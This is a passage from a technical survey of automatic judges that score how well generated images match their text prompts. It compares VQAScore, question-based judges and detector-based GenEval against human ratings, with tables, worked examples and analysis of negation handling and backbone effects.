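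CLIP-FlanT5 was trained with LLaVA-1.5's recipe and its mixture of 665,000 public VQA examples. Its Winoground group score was 46.0%, compared with 29.8% for LLaVA-1.5. The two-way encoding may explain the difference, but so may FlanT5's earlier training on more than 400 language datasets. The VQA examples made a larger difference, since CLIP-FlanT5 scored only 11.0% when trained on image captions alone.

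### Agreement with people on GenAI-Bench

People score 85.5% on Winoground, and VQAScore was still far behind them in 2024. It did much better than CLIPScore, which scored 7.8%, below chance. However, Winoground's images are photographs, and a judge of image generators needs to be tested on generated images.

Lin and colleagues made a benchmark called GenAI-Bench, and *GenAI-Bench* (2024) extended its human ratings to all 1,600 prompts. Two graphic designers wrote the prompts with suggestions from ChatGPT. About half the prompts require only basic skills, such as handling attributes and spatial relations. The other half also involve counting, comparison, negation, telling similar objects apart, or statements about every member of a group. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its prompt, and their agreement was good by the standards of this field (alpha of 0.72).

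*GenAI-Bench* compared every pair of images, including images for different prompts, and counted how often each judge agreed with human raters on which image matched its prompt better, or that the two matched equally well. VQAScore agreed with the raters on 64.1% of pairs, PickScore on 57.1%, DSG (using the same VQA model as VQAScore) on 54.6%, and CLIPScore on 50.8%. The same researchers designed both VQAScore and the test, but the raters saw only images and prompts, and VQAScore also did much better than DSG on these images in later work with other backbones.

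*GenAI-Bench* also tested whether VQAScore could pick the best of nine images for a prompt. With DALL-E 3, the average human rating was 4.03 for a random choice, 4.25 for VQAScore's choice, and 4.61 for the highest-rated image. VQAScore achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. Nearly all of its advantage over other judges came from the harder prompts. On basic prompts, its choices averaged 4.62 and DSG's averaged 4.61.

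Each VQAScore is a probability, but the average score is not the share of images that are correct. On the basic prompts in Lin and colleagues' first set of 527, Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged a VQAScore of 0.78, although people rated its images only 3.1 out of 5. DALL-E 3 averaged 0.90 and was rated 4.3. The scores put the two models in the right order, but 0.78 makes Stable Diffusion 2.1's images seem much better than they were.

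*GenAI-Bench* examined cases where people disagreed with VQAScore and found that the judge had miscounted large groups, overlooked small details or misread ambiguous phrases, for example taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. VQAScore also does poorly on prompts that require knowledge about the world. In *KnowVis*, its correlation with human labels on such prompts was at most 0.25.

### One question or many, with the same backbone

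Comparisons between judges often mix the effect of the scoring method with that of the model that answers the questions. Ramos and colleagues separated the two in October 2026 by running every method on the same model.

Three of their tests use human ratings: GenAI-Bench, the 160 TIFA prompts (TIFA160), and RichHF, a set of 955 images from the dataset introduced in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). For these the table gives Spearman correlations. For Winoground it gives the group score, and for negation the share of photographs for which the judge chose the right caption out of four. All results are for Qwen3.5-27B:

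| Judge | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF | Winoground | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8% | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| Agreement rule | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 65.8% | 88.3% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5% | 86.9% |

Soft-TIFA here averages the probability of "yes" over the questions that Ramos and colleagues' own question-writer produced. The agreement rule uses the same questions but compares each answer with the one the prompt implies. DEPICT averages the agreement rule's score with VQAScore.

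VQAScore beats Soft-TIFA by 0.152 on GenAI-Bench but trails it by 0.025 on TIFA160. The results by type of prompt suggest that splitting a prompt hurts on some difficult prompts, particularly those with a negation, but not on all of them. On GenAI-Bench's basic prompts the two were close, at 0.685 for VQAScore and 0.661 for Soft-TIFA, and they were nearly level on prompts that compare objects or tell similar ones apart. On prompts with a negation, however, VQAScore had a correlation of 0.534 with human ratings, while Soft-TIFA had almost none, at 0.062.

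The agreement rule confirms this. It handles negation and raises the correlation on GenAI-Bench from 0.546 to 0.671 without changing any questions. VQAScore's correlation is only 0.027 higher, and some of that difference may come from context lost when the prompt is split into separate questions. VQAScore's larger lead on Winoground, where everything depends on how the parts fit together, also suggests that separate questions lose context.

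TIFA160 has almost no negation. Only 0.1% of the questions that Ramos and colleagues' model generated for it had "no" as the expected answer. Its ratings also suit part-by-part judges, because the raters in *TIFA* counted missing or wrong elements, much as these judges do. Still, part-by-part judges have only a small advantage on TIFA160. Soft-TIFA beat VQAScore there with eight of eleven backbones, tied with one and lost with two, whereas VQAScore won on GenAI-Bench with all eleven.

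### Prompts that say "no"

Like DSG, Soft-TIFA treats "yes" as the correct answer to every question, which Ramos and colleagues call the fixed-YES assumption. For the prompt "a street with no cars", a natural question is "are there cars?", and the correct answer is "no". A judge that rewards only "yes" therefore scores an empty street lower than one full of cars.

The agreement rule, v × t + (1 − v) × (1 − t), avoids this because its second term gives credit when both answers are "no". Here v is again the probability of "yes" from the image and t the probability from the prompt. Suppose two images both show a street, but only one has cars. Let the model give 0.95 to whatever is present or requested and 0.05 to whatever is absent or excluded:

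| Question | t | v, empty street | v, street with cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a street? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Are there cars? | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| **Average of v (fixed YES)** | | **0.50** | **0.95** |
| **Average agreement** | | **0.91** | **0.50** |

For the question about cars, the empty street gets 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and the street with cars gets 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. (DEPICT's question weights are equal here.) The fixed-YES rule ranks the images in the wrong order, and a better VQA model would make the error larger.

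VQAScore also treats "yes" as the correct answer, but this does no harm because its question includes the negation. For a picture of an empty street, the right answer to "Does this figure show 'a street with no cars'?" is "yes". The model still has to interpret the word "no" correctly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of CLIP, and the best chose the right caption for only 39% of COCO photographs, where guessing gives 25%.

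Ramos and colleagues used the same test for the negation results above. It has 5,914 photographs, each with four captions. A caption can say that the image includes something, that it does not include something, or both. The wrong captions say that an absent object is present or that a present one is absent.

This explains how Soft-TIFA could do worse than guessing. For a photograph of a kitchen with a table and no people, the correct caption "this image does not include a person" becomes the question "is there a person?", the model rightly answers "no", and the caption scores close to 0. The false caption "this image does not include a table" becomes "is there a table?" and scores close to 1. When the correct caption was a pure negation, Soft-TIFA chose it only 2.6% of the time, compared with 84.4% for VQAScore.

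The 19% figure is a somewhat unfair measure of Soft-TIFA's design. Ramos and colleagues instructed their question-writer to phrase every question positively, which suits the agreement rule but is bound to cause errors under a rule that expects "yes". A question such as "Is the street free of cars?" would have worked under either rule. DSG generated its own questions and still scored only 35%, partly because it often found no atoms in a negated caption and so produced no questions for it.

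The agreement rule depends on the model inferring the expected answer from the prompt. On the negated captions that Ramos and colleagues could check automatically, it was correct for 97.6% of the questions. Even CLIP improves greatly with a similar approach. *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) matches the positive part of a caption separately, then corrects the score according to whether the object the caption says is absent appears in the image. With a version of CLIP, this method reaches 82.4% on this test.

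### What averaging the two adds

VQAScore and the agreement rule make different mistakes, so averaging them helps. They ranked 19% of the image pairs from GenAI-Bench in opposite orders. On those pairs, VQAScore was right 53% of the time and the agreement rule 47%, while their average was right 60% of the time.

DEPICT's lead over VQAScore on GenAI-Bench is statistically reliable but small, at 0.022. DEPICT took 0.49 seconds to score an image, compared with 0.10 for VQAScore, mostly because its model has to write the questions. VQAScore alone seems the better choice for ranking generators on ordinary prompts. DEPICT's separate answers are more useful for finding which part of an image is wrong.

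### Changing only the backbone

The choice of backbone can matter more than the choice between these judges. Ramos and colleagues ran VQAScore with its original question on many models. A selection of the Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Backbone | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-FlanT5 (the original) | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
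| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.723 | 0.752 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.527 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.462 | 0.496 | 0.369 |

Replacing CLIP-FlanT5 with Qwen3-VL-4B raised the correlation by 0.075 on GenAI-Bench and 0.124 on RichHF, but lowered it by 0.037 on TIFA160. With this small model, VQAScore beat all seven scorers trained on ratings or a larger model's answers on GenAI-Bench and RichHF, but not on TIFA160. Newer models did not always do better. Qwen3.8-27B did worse on all three tests than the two earlier Qwen models of the same size, and Gemma-4-12B, which has no separate vision encoder, did worse than the original CLIP-FlanT5 from 2024.

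Comparing judges across papers is risky because the judges may use different models. When both use Gemma-4-31B, VQAScore has a higher correlation on GenAI-Bench than Soft-TIFA, 0.701 to 0.608. But VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 reaches only 0.553, so comparing that result with Soft-TIFA on Gemma-4-31B could wrongly suggest that asking many questions works better than asking one. Unless both judges use the same model, much of a new judge's apparent advantage over VQAScore may come from its newer model.

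Generators' scores are also hard to compare when they are computed with different models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, found that CLIP-FlanT5 could not distinguish between similar generators, so they computed VQAScore with OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. Their best generator scored 0.789 on GenAI-Bench's prompts. That score doesn't show whether the generator is better or worse than one that scored 0.80 with CLIP-FlanT5, because the two models may assign quite different probabilities to the same image.

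The wording of the question also matters for some backbones. Lin and colleagues tried 16 wordings on Winoground. CLIP-FlanT5's group score stayed between 40.8% and 46.5%, but LLaVA-1.5's ranged from 18.2% to 35.0%. A reported VQAScore is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the backbone and the exact question.

Different judges are not interchangeable even when they share a backbone. *JoLT* (2026), a study of high-resolution image generation, ran VQAScore, DSG and two other judges on Qwen3.6-27B and compared them with five more. Across the nine, the average correlation between two judges' scores for the same images was only 0.245. *JoLT* therefore relied mainly on human ratings for its claims about matching the prompt.

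## T2IScoreScore, Gecko and LPG-Bench: agreement depends on the test

How well a judge agrees with people depends on the prompts, how people gave their ratings, and what the judge has to do. Changing any of these can change which judge agrees with them best.

### Images with a known number of errors

In 2024 Saxon and colleagues built a test, T2IScoreScore, that replaces ratings with counted errors. Each of its 165 "semantic error graphs" has one prompt and 4 to 76 images, grouped by the errors they contain. For the prompt "a boy in a green shirt poses with some fruit", one group has no errors, one lacks the fruit, one has a blue shirt, and one has both errors. A path through the graph starts at the correct images and adds errors, so a good judge's scores should fall along the path.

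The images come from three sources. For some graphs, Saxon and colleagues generated images from altered prompts that left out part of the original. For others, they collected stock photographs and wrote a prompt to fit some of them. For the rest, they generated many images from one prompt and labelled the generator's own mistakes. Three people checked every graph.

The ordering score is the Spearman correlation between error counts and the judge's scores along each path, with the sign reversed so that 1 is best. The separation score compares the judge's scores for neighbouring groups on a path using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference, across all cutoffs, between the shares of the two groups that score at or below the cutoff. It is 1 if the two groups' scores don't overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution.

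### One graph by hand

Suppose each group in the example has two images. One judge gives continuous scores, as CLIPScore does. The other checks for a boy, a green shirt on him and fruit, but in two images it fails to detect that the shirt is blue.

| Group | Errors | Continuous judge | Question-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green shirt, fruit | 0 | 0.80, 0.76 | 1, 1 |
| Green shirt, no fruit | 1 | 0.71, 0.69 | 0.67, 0.67 |
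| Blue shirt, fruit | 1 | 0.78, 0.74 | 1, 0.67 |
| Blue shirt, no fruit | 2 | 0.66, 0.64 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| **Ordering** | | **0.90** | **0.87** |
| **Separation** | | **0.875** | **0.625** |

On the path through "green shirt, no fruit", the continuous judge makes no mistakes but gets an ordering score of 0.96. Spearman correlation reaches 1 only if images with the same number of errors get the same score, which puts continuous judges at a slight disadvantage. On the other path, the judge scores one image of a blue shirt higher than a correct image, and its ordering score is 0.84.

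The question-based judge orders the images almost as well as the continuous judge but separates them much worse. With three questions, it can give only four different scores, so one wrong answer about a shirt gives a wrong image the same score as the correct ones. The continuous judge fully separates three of the four neighbouring pairs of groups, while the question-based judge fully separates only one.

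Separation also makes judges with continuous scores look better than they are. It ignores direction, so a judge that gave the worse images higher scores could still get 1. Random scores also do well on groups about as small as T2IScoreScore's. If two groups have one image each, any two different scores separate them perfectly, and with three images each, random scores without ties average 0.57.

### CLIPScore against the question-based judges

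The table compares CLIPScore with TIFA and DSG when these use GPT-4V, the strongest VLM in the test. All figures are percentages of a perfect score:

| Measure and images | CLIPScore | TIFA | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, all graphs | 71.4 | 77.9 | 79.6 |
| Ordering, altered prompts | 75.0 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Ordering, photographs | 58.0 | 61.6 | 73.7 |
| Ordering, generators' own mistakes | 69.3 | 69.5 | 73.0 |
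| Separation, all graphs | 90.7 | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| Separation, generators' own mistakes | 90.3 | 73.7 | 76.6 |

Saxon and colleagues tested 14 versions of TIFA and DSG, using various VLMs. On the generators' own mistakes, CLIPScore ordered images better than ten of these versions, with roughly a millionth of the computation that the GPT-4V versions need. They concluded that judges that need little computation, like CLIPScore, are sufficient or even preferable for detecting errors of this kind.

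That conclusion relies too much on separation. On the more trustworthy ordering scores, the GPT-4V versions lead by six to eight points overall, though TIFA's lead nearly disappears on the generators' own mistakes. The test also had no judge that combined a VLM with continuous scores, as VQAScore does, so it can't show whether TIFA and DSG were limited by their VLMs' perception or by their coarse scoring.

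### Stronger backbones and checked images

*CROC* (Leiter, Asano and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test, with VQAScore among the judges. Each case has two prompts that differ in one property, such as "a white sheep" and "a blue sheep", and images generated from both. The judge should score matching prompt-image pairs above mismatched ones. The larger set has more than a million pairs, but people rated how well the images matched their prompts for a sample of only 500 cases. For a smaller set on eight difficult subjects, including counting, negation and body parts, one person went through 56,000 images and removed more than half as failures.

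On the larger set, VQAScore with its original backbone was best in six of twelve settings, and judges based on image-text similarity were best in five. On the smaller, fully checked set, the judges fell into two groups when choosing the right image for a prompt. CLIPScore and four others averaged at most 0.4 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so they chose correctly at most 70% of the time. VQAScore and its close relatives averaged at least 0.7, or 85% correct. With GPT-4o as its backbone, VQAScore scored 0.13 higher than the best open judge.

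Bad labels may explain part of the difference between the two sets, since a judge loses points for correctly detecting a failed image. The smaller set also has harder subjects, which may contribute to the difference. When judges had to choose between two prompts for one image, the lead was much smaller, and the similarity-based judges did better on actions and shapes.

### Known errors or opinions?

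Saxon and colleagues argue that counting errors is more objective than collecting ratings. People may disagree about whether a missing bowl of fruit is worse than a shirt of the wrong colour. T2IScoreScore doesn't compare these two errors, because no path in its error graph connects the images with one to the images with the other.

If one generator on a leaderboard tends to leave things out and another tends to mix up colours, their ranking depends on how much each error counts. A judge could order the images in all 165 graphs perfectly and still rank these two generators differently from people. Known errors are a better test of what a judge can detect, but human ratings are needed to find out whether it weights each error as people would.

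*SVGFaith* (2026), a test of judges for vector graphics, combines controlled errors with human comparisons of real outputs, in which quality varies along with the match to the prompt. Vector graphics consist of separate elements, so each controlled error can change a single element and leave the rest alone.

### Gecko: the same images, rated in four ways

Gecko, which Wiles and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, tests how much the way people rate images matters. Half of its 2,000 prompts come from existing collections. The other half are new, mostly written by a language model to cover twelve skills such as counting, spatial relations and written text. Forty raters judged images from four generators by scoring them from 1 to 5, marking which words of the prompt matched, answering DSG's questions, or choosing between two images. The rating took 2,675 hours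 and produced about 108,000 answers.

The rating format changed how the generators compared. With the existing prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 0.67 on the 1-to-5 scale (rescaled to 0–1), almost level with the best generator's 0.68. When people answered DSG's questions about the same images, it scored 0.76, below the other generators' 0.83 to 0.86. With the new prompts, it came last in all three of these formats.

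The format also changed which judges scored well. The table gives each judge's Spearman correlation with the 1-to-5 ratings and how often it matched people's choice between two images. Wiles and colleagues' own judge, also called Gecko, has two versions. The first uses PaLI, as do TIFA and DSG, while the second and VQAScore use Google's newer Gemini Flash.

| Judge | Existing prompts: ratings | Existing prompts: choices | New prompts: ratings | New prompts: choices |
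|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.16 | 54.4% | 0.18 | 67.2% |
| PyramidCLIP | 0.27 | 64.3% | 0.25 | 70.7% |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 41.7% | 0.32 | 53.2% |
| DSG | 0.47 | 49.6% | 0.45 | 58.1% |
| Gecko (PaLI) | 0.55 | 62.1% | 0.52 | 74.6% |
| VQAScore | 0.54 | 73.1% | 0.57 | 76.5% |
| Gecko (Gemini Flash) | 0.58 | 72.2% | 0.59 | 78.8% |

DSG's correlation with the ratings is more than twice CLIPScore's, but CLIPScore matches people's choices more often. PyramidCLIP, a variant of CLIP, beats DSG by more than twelve points on this second measure. The likely reason is again coarse scores, since a judge that gives both images the same score is counted wrong whenever people prefer one of them. *WeGenBench* (2026) warns that ties and scores from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 can severely bias plain accuracy and Cohen's kappa. The Gecko judge extends TIFA by covering the prompt better, filtering out invented questions,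 and using answer probabilities instead of plain answers. With the same VQA model, its accuracy at matching people's choices was about 20 points higher than TIFA's.

CLIPScore did worst at ranking generators. Human ratings showed a clear difference in five of the six pairs of generators, and CLIPScore reversed two of these, while no other judge reversed any. Wiles and colleagues give an example of how a judge can be good at choosing between images but bad at ranking generators. Generator A is far better than B on one prompt and slightly worse on two others. A judge gives A 0.1 on all three prompts and B 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8. It prefers the right image every time, but its averages are 0.10 for A and 0.55 for B, so it wrongly ranks B above A. A judge's scores need to mean the same thing across prompts if they are averaged to rank generators, but not if they are only used to choose between two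 images for the same prompt.

### How high agreement can go

The best judge's correlation of 0.59 with the ratings looks low, but disagreement among people puts the maximum below 1. On the new prompts, alpha for the 1-to-5 scale was about 0.58. If alpha is roughly the reliability of a single rating, a judge that knew the true value of every image would have a correlation of about

√(3α / (1 + 2α)) = √(1.74 / 2.16) ≈ 0.90

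with the average of three ratings. Random disagreement among raters therefore leaves plenty of room above 0.59.

The choice of rating format matters more. People's word-by-word marks and their 1-to-5 ratings of the same images correlated at only 0.53 to 0.67, depending on the generator and the prompts. The best judge therefore agreed with the 1-to-5 ratings about as well as the word-by-word marks did. Much of a judge's apparent error may come from how the raters were asked to score the images.

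The results were similar when people chose between two images. Wiles and colleagues selected 1,256 "reliable" prompts on which raters largely agreed. On these prompts, human ratings predicted which image people would choose about 71% of the time. The Gecko judge with Gemini Flash predicted the choice 74% of the time on the existing prompts and 80% on the new ones, although tied ratings may have lowered the human figure.

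Good judges look somewhat better on the reliable prompts. Among prompts from existing collections, keeping only the reliable ones raises VQAScore's correlation with the 1-to-5 ratings from 0.54 to 0.59 and lowers CLIPScore's from 0.16 to 0.09. But raters agree more on simple prompts, so dropping the disputed ones makes the test easier as well as making the labels cleaner. In the existing collections, the prompts with the most agreement averaged 54 characters, and those with the most disagreement averaged 173.

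### LPG-Bench: prompts of 250 words

*TIT-Score* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on much longer prompts. For its benchmark, LPG-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded 200 themes into prompts averaging more than 250 words. Thirteen generators each made an image for every prompt, and 15 people compared the images in pairs, giving 12,832 comparisons after ties were excluded.

Several well-known judges did no better than chance. CLIPScore agreed with people on 48.5% of the comparisons, and the learned scorers PickScore and HPS on about 49%. CLIP's 77-token limit is a likely cause, since it cuts off most of a 250-word prompt. Wang and colleagues calculate that a judge needs 50.73% to be significantly better than chance. ImageReward just passes, with 50.8%. But the calculation treats all comparisons as independent even though they reuse the same 2,600 images, so the real threshold is probably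 higher.

Wang and colleagues' own judge, TIT-Score, compares the prompt with a description of the image rather than with the image itself. A VLM writes the description in 250 to 350 words, without seeing the prompt. A text model then turns the description and the prompt into vectors, and their cosine similarity is the score. In another version, a large language model grades the similarity instead.

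| Judge | Agreement on pairs | Correlation with people's ranking of the generators |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 48.5% | −0.16 |
| VQAScore | 58.2% | 0.63 |
| LMM4LMM, a VLM trained as a judge | 59.2% | 0.68 |
| TIT-Score with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4% | 0.93 |

People ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image second, behind Qwen-Image. VQAScore ranked Gemini third, while LMM4LMM ranked it eighth and CLIPScore ranked it ninth. VQAScore had the same top three generators as people but swapped second and third place. Its largest error was ranking Kolors 2.1 twelfth when people ranked it fourth, which accounts for nearly half of the total squared difference between the two rankings. With only thirteen generators, one such error can lower the correlation a lot.

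Wang and colleagues also asked VLMs to score the match directly. One version of Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on only 4.1% of the comparisons and another on 9.4%. Most likely, the models gave most pairs the same score and ties counted as wrong. Without ties, agreement this low would mean that the models almost always preferred the worse image, which is much less likely. Wang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to unstable scoring, but unstable scores would agree with people about half the time. The scores were probably too coarse for this test, so the result is weak evidence that a judge needs to describe the image first.

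LPG-Bench's final verdicts also don't show how much its raters disagreed. An image could win six votes to two if the other seven raters called it a tie, and three senior reviewers decided the most disputed cases. Each comparison counts the same, whether the vote was 15 to 0 or 6 to 2. TIT-Score's 66.4% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a single rater would have agreed with the final verdict.

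### Judges that barely agree with each other

In *JoLT*, nine judges scored 1,600 images, and the average correlation between judges was 0.245. Two versions of DSG correlated at 0.88 and two versions of CLIPScore at 0.61, but no other pair exceeded 0.48. LMM4LMM's scores were almost unrelated to the other judges' scores. Differences in prompt difficulty don't explain the low agreement, because comparing scores only within each prompt gave nearly the same average. However, the images all came from versions of one generator, and judges may agree more when the images differ more in quality.

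Two judges sometimes disagree because they measure different things. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) studies figurative prompts, which a generator may draw literally. If the prompt calls a lawyer a shark, for example, the image may show a real shark in a courtroom. A judge like TIFA counts the shark as correct because the prompt mentions one. Across 200 images, this judge's scores had almost no correlation (−0.04) with a score for whether each thing played its proper role. Of five generators, Grok Imagine ranked first on the role score and last on the TIFA-like score.

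Judges that follow the same instructions seem to agree more, even when their underlying models differ. In *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026), GPT-4o's and Gemini's grades for scientific figures had correlations between 0.58 and 0.63, though on only 46 pairs of images. In *Blending Concepts*, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 ranked the top five generators in the same order.

TIT-Score did well on LPG-Bench but didn't match people's judgments in *JoLT*. *JoLT* compares its own method of making high-resolution images with three others, and its method scored lowest on TIT-Score, VQAScore and DSG. People thought its images matched the prompt better than those of two of the rivals, in 68% and 69% of comparisons, and had no clear preference between it and the third. They also found its images more detailed than those of all three rivals, in about 76% of comparisons, which may have influenced their answers about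 the prompt.

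## GenEval: checking images with an object detector

TIFA, DSG and VQAScore rely on a VLM's answers, and a wrong "yes" comes with no explanation. A detector-based judge's verdicts can be explained, because they follow from fixed rules about the boxes the detector draws. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the best-known judge of this kind and a set of prompts made for it.

### The prompts

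A program generates GenEval's 553 prompts by filling six templates with random words. The objects come from the 80 classes in COCO, the photo dataset used to train the detector. The program also uses ten colours, the numbers two to four, and four positions (above, below, left of and right of).

| Category | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a backpack |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop |
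| Counting | 80 | a photo of two backpacks |
| Colour | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear |
| Two coloured objects | 100 | a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave |

A generator normally makes four images per prompt. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. Each category's score is the share of its images that pass, and the GenEval score is the average of the six category scores.

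### One prompt, step by step

GenEval's own prompts never combine a colour with a position, but Bhatnagar later applied its rules to prompts that do. Checking such a prompt involves every step except counting. Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a green suitcase left of a dog" and the image is 1,000 pixels wide.

1. **Objects.** The detector, Mask2Former, gives each object it finds a class, a confidence, a box and a mask that marks the object's pixels. GenEval keeps objects with a confidence above 0.3. Suppose it finds a suitcase (0.88) between pixels 100 and 400 from the left edge and a dog (0.95) between 450 and 850. If either were missing, the image would fail here.
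2. **Position.** The centres of the boxes are at 250 and 650. To count as left of the dog, the suitcase's centre must be further left by more than a tenth of the two widths added together, which is 0.1 × (300 + 400) = 70 pixels. The distance is 400, so the position is right.
3. **Colour.** GenEval cuts out the suitcase's box and paints everything outside the mask grey. CLIP then compares the cutout with phrases such as "a photo of a green suitcase" for each of the ten colours, and the most similar colour wins. If green gets 0.27 and blue 0.25, the suitcase counts as green.
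4. **Verdict.** Every check succeeded, so the image passes. If CLIP had chosen blue, the image would have failed, and GenEval would have given the wrong colour as the reason.

Ghosh and colleagues used human labels to choose these settings. For prompts with two coloured objects, CLIP's agreement with people beyond chance (kappa) was 0.01 when it saw the whole image and 0.49 when it saw the cutout. For counting, they raised the required confidence to 0.9 because the detector tends to draw extra boxes around groups of similar objects. The change increased kappa from 0.37 to 0.65.

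GenEval sets an upper limit on the number of objects only for counting prompts, so an image with three books and two laptops passes for "a photo of a book and a laptop". In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) scored the same images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium under GenEval's rule and under a stricter rule that required the exact number of every object. The model's score fell from 0.64 to 0.51 under the stricter rule.

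### Agreement with people in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues had five crowd workers label each of 1,200 images. The image generators Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL each produced a third of the images, and the rest came from a web search for existing images that fit the prompts. GenEval agreed with the workers 83% of the time, and two workers agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five workers agreed, GenEval agreed with them 91% of the time.

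CLIPScore came surprisingly close to GenEval, with 80% on all images and 87% on the unanimous ones, although it benefited from a passing score tuned separately for each category. GenEval's lead was largest for positions, at 82% to 68%. It trailed on single objects, at 95% to 99%, but nearly all of those images were correct, so a judge that passed everything would also have done very well.

GenEval was also stricter than the raters overall. They accepted 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images and 72% of IF-XL's, while GenEval scored the two generators at 50% and 61%.

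### Correct images that fail

Many of GenEval's mistakes follow from its design. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a suitcase under a table. Suppose the table's box, including the legs, runs from 300 to 700 pixels below the top of the image, and the box of an upright suitcase between the legs runs from 430 to 680. The suitcase's centre is then 55 pixels lower than the table's. To count as "below", it must be lower by more than a tenth of the boxes' combined height, which is 0.1 × (400 + 250) = 65 pixels, so the image fails even though the suitcase is clearly under the table. A flat suitcase on the floor would pass because its centre is lower.

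The colour step can go wrong on objects with holes. The detector's mask often includes the hole, so the image given to CLIP also includes whatever is behind the object. A red bicycle on a lawn could count as green. Ghosh and colleagues also found that the detector sometimes merges overlapping objects of the same kind into one box, and that it does poorly on clip art and other simple drawings.

Other mistakes come from what the detector learned from COCO. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When the generator Bagel drew a dining table from a different view, the detector labelled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, and GenEval marked the dining table as missing. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, Bagel correctly placed a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. They attribute this error to COCO, where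 toothbrushes are mostly in bathrooms or people's hands and things in the sky are often birds. If they are right, GenEval favours generators whose pictures look like COCO photographs.

Sometimes the prompt is ambiguous. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear, a separate class in COCO. When Zhang and Liu counted teddy bears as bears, all of these images passed. For "a black kite and a green bear", the model drew the kite as a bird of prey.

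Most of these errors are false fails, which become more likely as prompts get longer. An image with two coloured objects has to pass four checks. If each check independently passed 95% of correct images, about 81% of correct images would pass all four.

### T2I-CompBench and its specialised checkers

T2I-CompBench, another popular benchmark from 2023, uses a different checker for each kind of prompt. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes an extended version with 2,400 test prompts in eight categories.

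For colours, shapes and textures, a VQA model called BLIP answers a short question about each object, such as "a green bench?" and "a red car?", and the score is the product of the probabilities of "yes". For positions and counts, the benchmark uses a detector called UniDet, whose training images came from COCO and three other collections. One object counts as left of another if its centre is further left, the centres are further apart horizontally than vertically, and the area the boxes share is less than 0.1 of the area they cover together. With the same limit for "below", a suitcase that fills a fifth of the table's box would fail here too.

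For "in front of", another model estimates how far away each object is. The boxes must also overlap by more than 0.5, so a small cat in front of a large chair fails even if the distances are right.

T2I-CompBench gives partial credit for counting. If the prompt asks for one pear and three knives and the image has one pear and two knives, the image scores 0.75, whereas a pass-or-fail rule like GenEval's would give it 0.

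The specialised checkers agreed with people better than CLIPScore did, but how well they did depended on the category. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Prompts | Specialised checker | CLIPScore | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Texture | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Shape | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Left, right, above, below | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| In front, behind | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
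| Counting | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Complex prompts | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

For complex prompts, the specialised score is the average of the BLIP, UniDet and CLIPScore scores, and GPT-4V clearly did better than this average. Fixed rules work best when the prompt asks for exactly what they check. For colours, asking BLIP about each object separately also worked better than asking a single question about the whole prompt, which had a correlation of 0.62.

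### The audit of December 2025

GenEval became a standard test, and its detector and rules stayed the same while generators changed. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues compared its scores with new human labels. They used eight generators released from 2022 to 2025, with one image per prompt. For six of them, they also made images from longer, rewritten prompts. This gave 14 sets of 553 images. Three people judged each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations.

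The table gives the percentage of images that people and GenEval accepted. The gap is the human score minus GenEval's, as the audit reports it:

| Generator | People | GenEval | Gap | People, rewritten | GenEval, rewritten | Gap, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
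| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
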